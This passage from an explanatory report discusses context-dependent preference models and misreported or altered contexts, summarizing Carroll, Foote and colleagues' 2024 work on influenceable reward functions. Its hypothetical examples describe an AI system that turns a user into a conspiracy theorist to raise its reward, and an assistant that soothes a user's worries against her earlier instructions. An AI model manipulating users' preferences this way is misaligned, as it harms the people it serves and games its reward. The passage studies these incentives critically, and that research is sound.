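The best reply to the argument is to ask people directly about the uncertain case. A researcher can tell a judge that a summary has a certain chance of going to a phone and otherwise goes to a specialist's file, ask which summary they would send, and vary the chance until the judge has no preference. In the first example, where the differences are 1 and −2, the judge should be indifferent when the first context has a probability of two thirds. If the second difference is really −4, the judge should be indifferent at 80 per cent. The answers fix the common scale without any assumption about noise levels in the two contexts. Koch and colleagues use a similar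 idea in their theory, where rankings of policies within one state of the world can't separate people's utilities from their beliefs, and comparisons across states provide the missing information.

Comparing utilities across contexts works if one person could be in either context or is responsible for both, though the questions are harder and people may answer them less reliably. If the contexts belong to different people, a judge's answer shows only how that judge weighs one person's needs against another's. A specialist and a patient may give different answers, and their choices can't show, even in principle, which answer is right.

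### Misreported and altered contexts

All the arguments so far take the context as a fact that the system has to discover. But the people and the systems involved can affect it:

1. A context function ranks replies according to the context.
2. A user may misreport the context to get a different reply.
3. A system's replies may change the context, for example by changing what the user wants.
4. A context function can therefore be accurate in every context and still lead to the wrong reply, or reward a system for changing people.

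Misreporting often does no harm. A user who says that a summary is for a phone, when it is for a file, presumably wants a short summary and gets one. A false report matters when the function allows some replies only in certain contexts, or when the reply affects somebody else. In these cases, the report is evidence of the context but does not prove it. If 10 per cent of users are doctors who all say so, and 5 per cent of the others falsely claim to be doctors, about 69 per cent of the claims are true. Better verification raises this figure but takes more effort and reduces privacy, so misreporting is a problem in practice.

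Changes in what people want are harder to deal with. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model them by giving a person a cognitive state $\theta$, which includes everything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. After every action of the AI system, both the outside world and the person's state can change:

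$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world and $a_t$ is the system's action at time $t$. $\theta$ is what this report calls a context, and the system's own replies can alter it.

In their simplest example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. At first, Bob does not want to see them, and he values the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further one at 100. Suppose that showing him nothing is worth 0. Over $H$ steps, a system that always shows him conspiracy theories earns

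$$-100+100(H-1)=100(H-2)$$

which is positive whenever there are more than two steps. After ten steps, the total is 800. The reward function is right about what Bob wants at every moment, and maximising it turns him into someone he did not want to become.

One might let Bob's original preferences decide instead. That protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories:

| Preferences that count | Bob starts out uninterested | Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist |
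|---|---|---|
| Those he has at each moment | Always show them | Always show them |
| Those he has at the start | Never show them | Always show them |

But if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the second rule locks in his preferences, because the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot whose user at first approves of his own unhealthy thinking. A system that optimises for his initial preferences would encourage that thinking, although he might later have questioned it.

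Carroll and colleagues point out that adding $\theta$ to the description of the state gives the model more context but leaves the normative question open. A context function can correctly record what Bob prefers in each state without showing which state's preferences the model should follow. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single way of acting is best according to all the reward functions the person could come to have.

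The endorsement test described earlier, in which we tell judges about the context and ask whether they stand by the reversal, doesn't help much either. Another of the paper's examples concerns Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that she is more satisfied if it soothes her worries about her health. Alice ends up content with her diet and endorses what the assistant did. The earlier Alice would have been horrified, so the result of the test depends on when we ask her.

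A rule that influence by the system never counts would also exclude influence that seems desirable. Carroll and colleagues observe that the same numbers can apply to such a case. For instance, someone who dreads exercise may come to love it after an assistant talks them into a few runs. Replacing the conspiracy theories with runs leaves the calculation unchanged, so whatever distinguishes the two cases lies outside the reward functions.

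Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found a flaw in each. Some reward undesirable influence, while others make the system so cautious that it may do nothing in many settings. Making the system plan only a few steps ahead can remove some incentives to influence people. In Bob's case, for example, there is nothing to gain over two steps. But they found that short horizons can create other such incentives.

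They are still cautiously optimistic. People have no theory of which preferences should count, but they still help friends whose preferences change, and they usually do it in ways everyone finds acceptable. An AI system might learn to do the same. It also helps that many contexts are outside the system's control. For example, sending summary a rather than b does not turn a specialist's file into a phone alert.

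After a year of short summaries, the specialist might lose patience with long ones and prefer the short summary, a, to the long one, b, even for the file. That preference would be genuine, and a context function that included the specialist's reading habits would predict it correctly. But the service would still have to decide whether to send a or go back to sending b. This is a limit in principle, because even a complete record of the specialist's choices before and after the change would not settle which preference should have authority.
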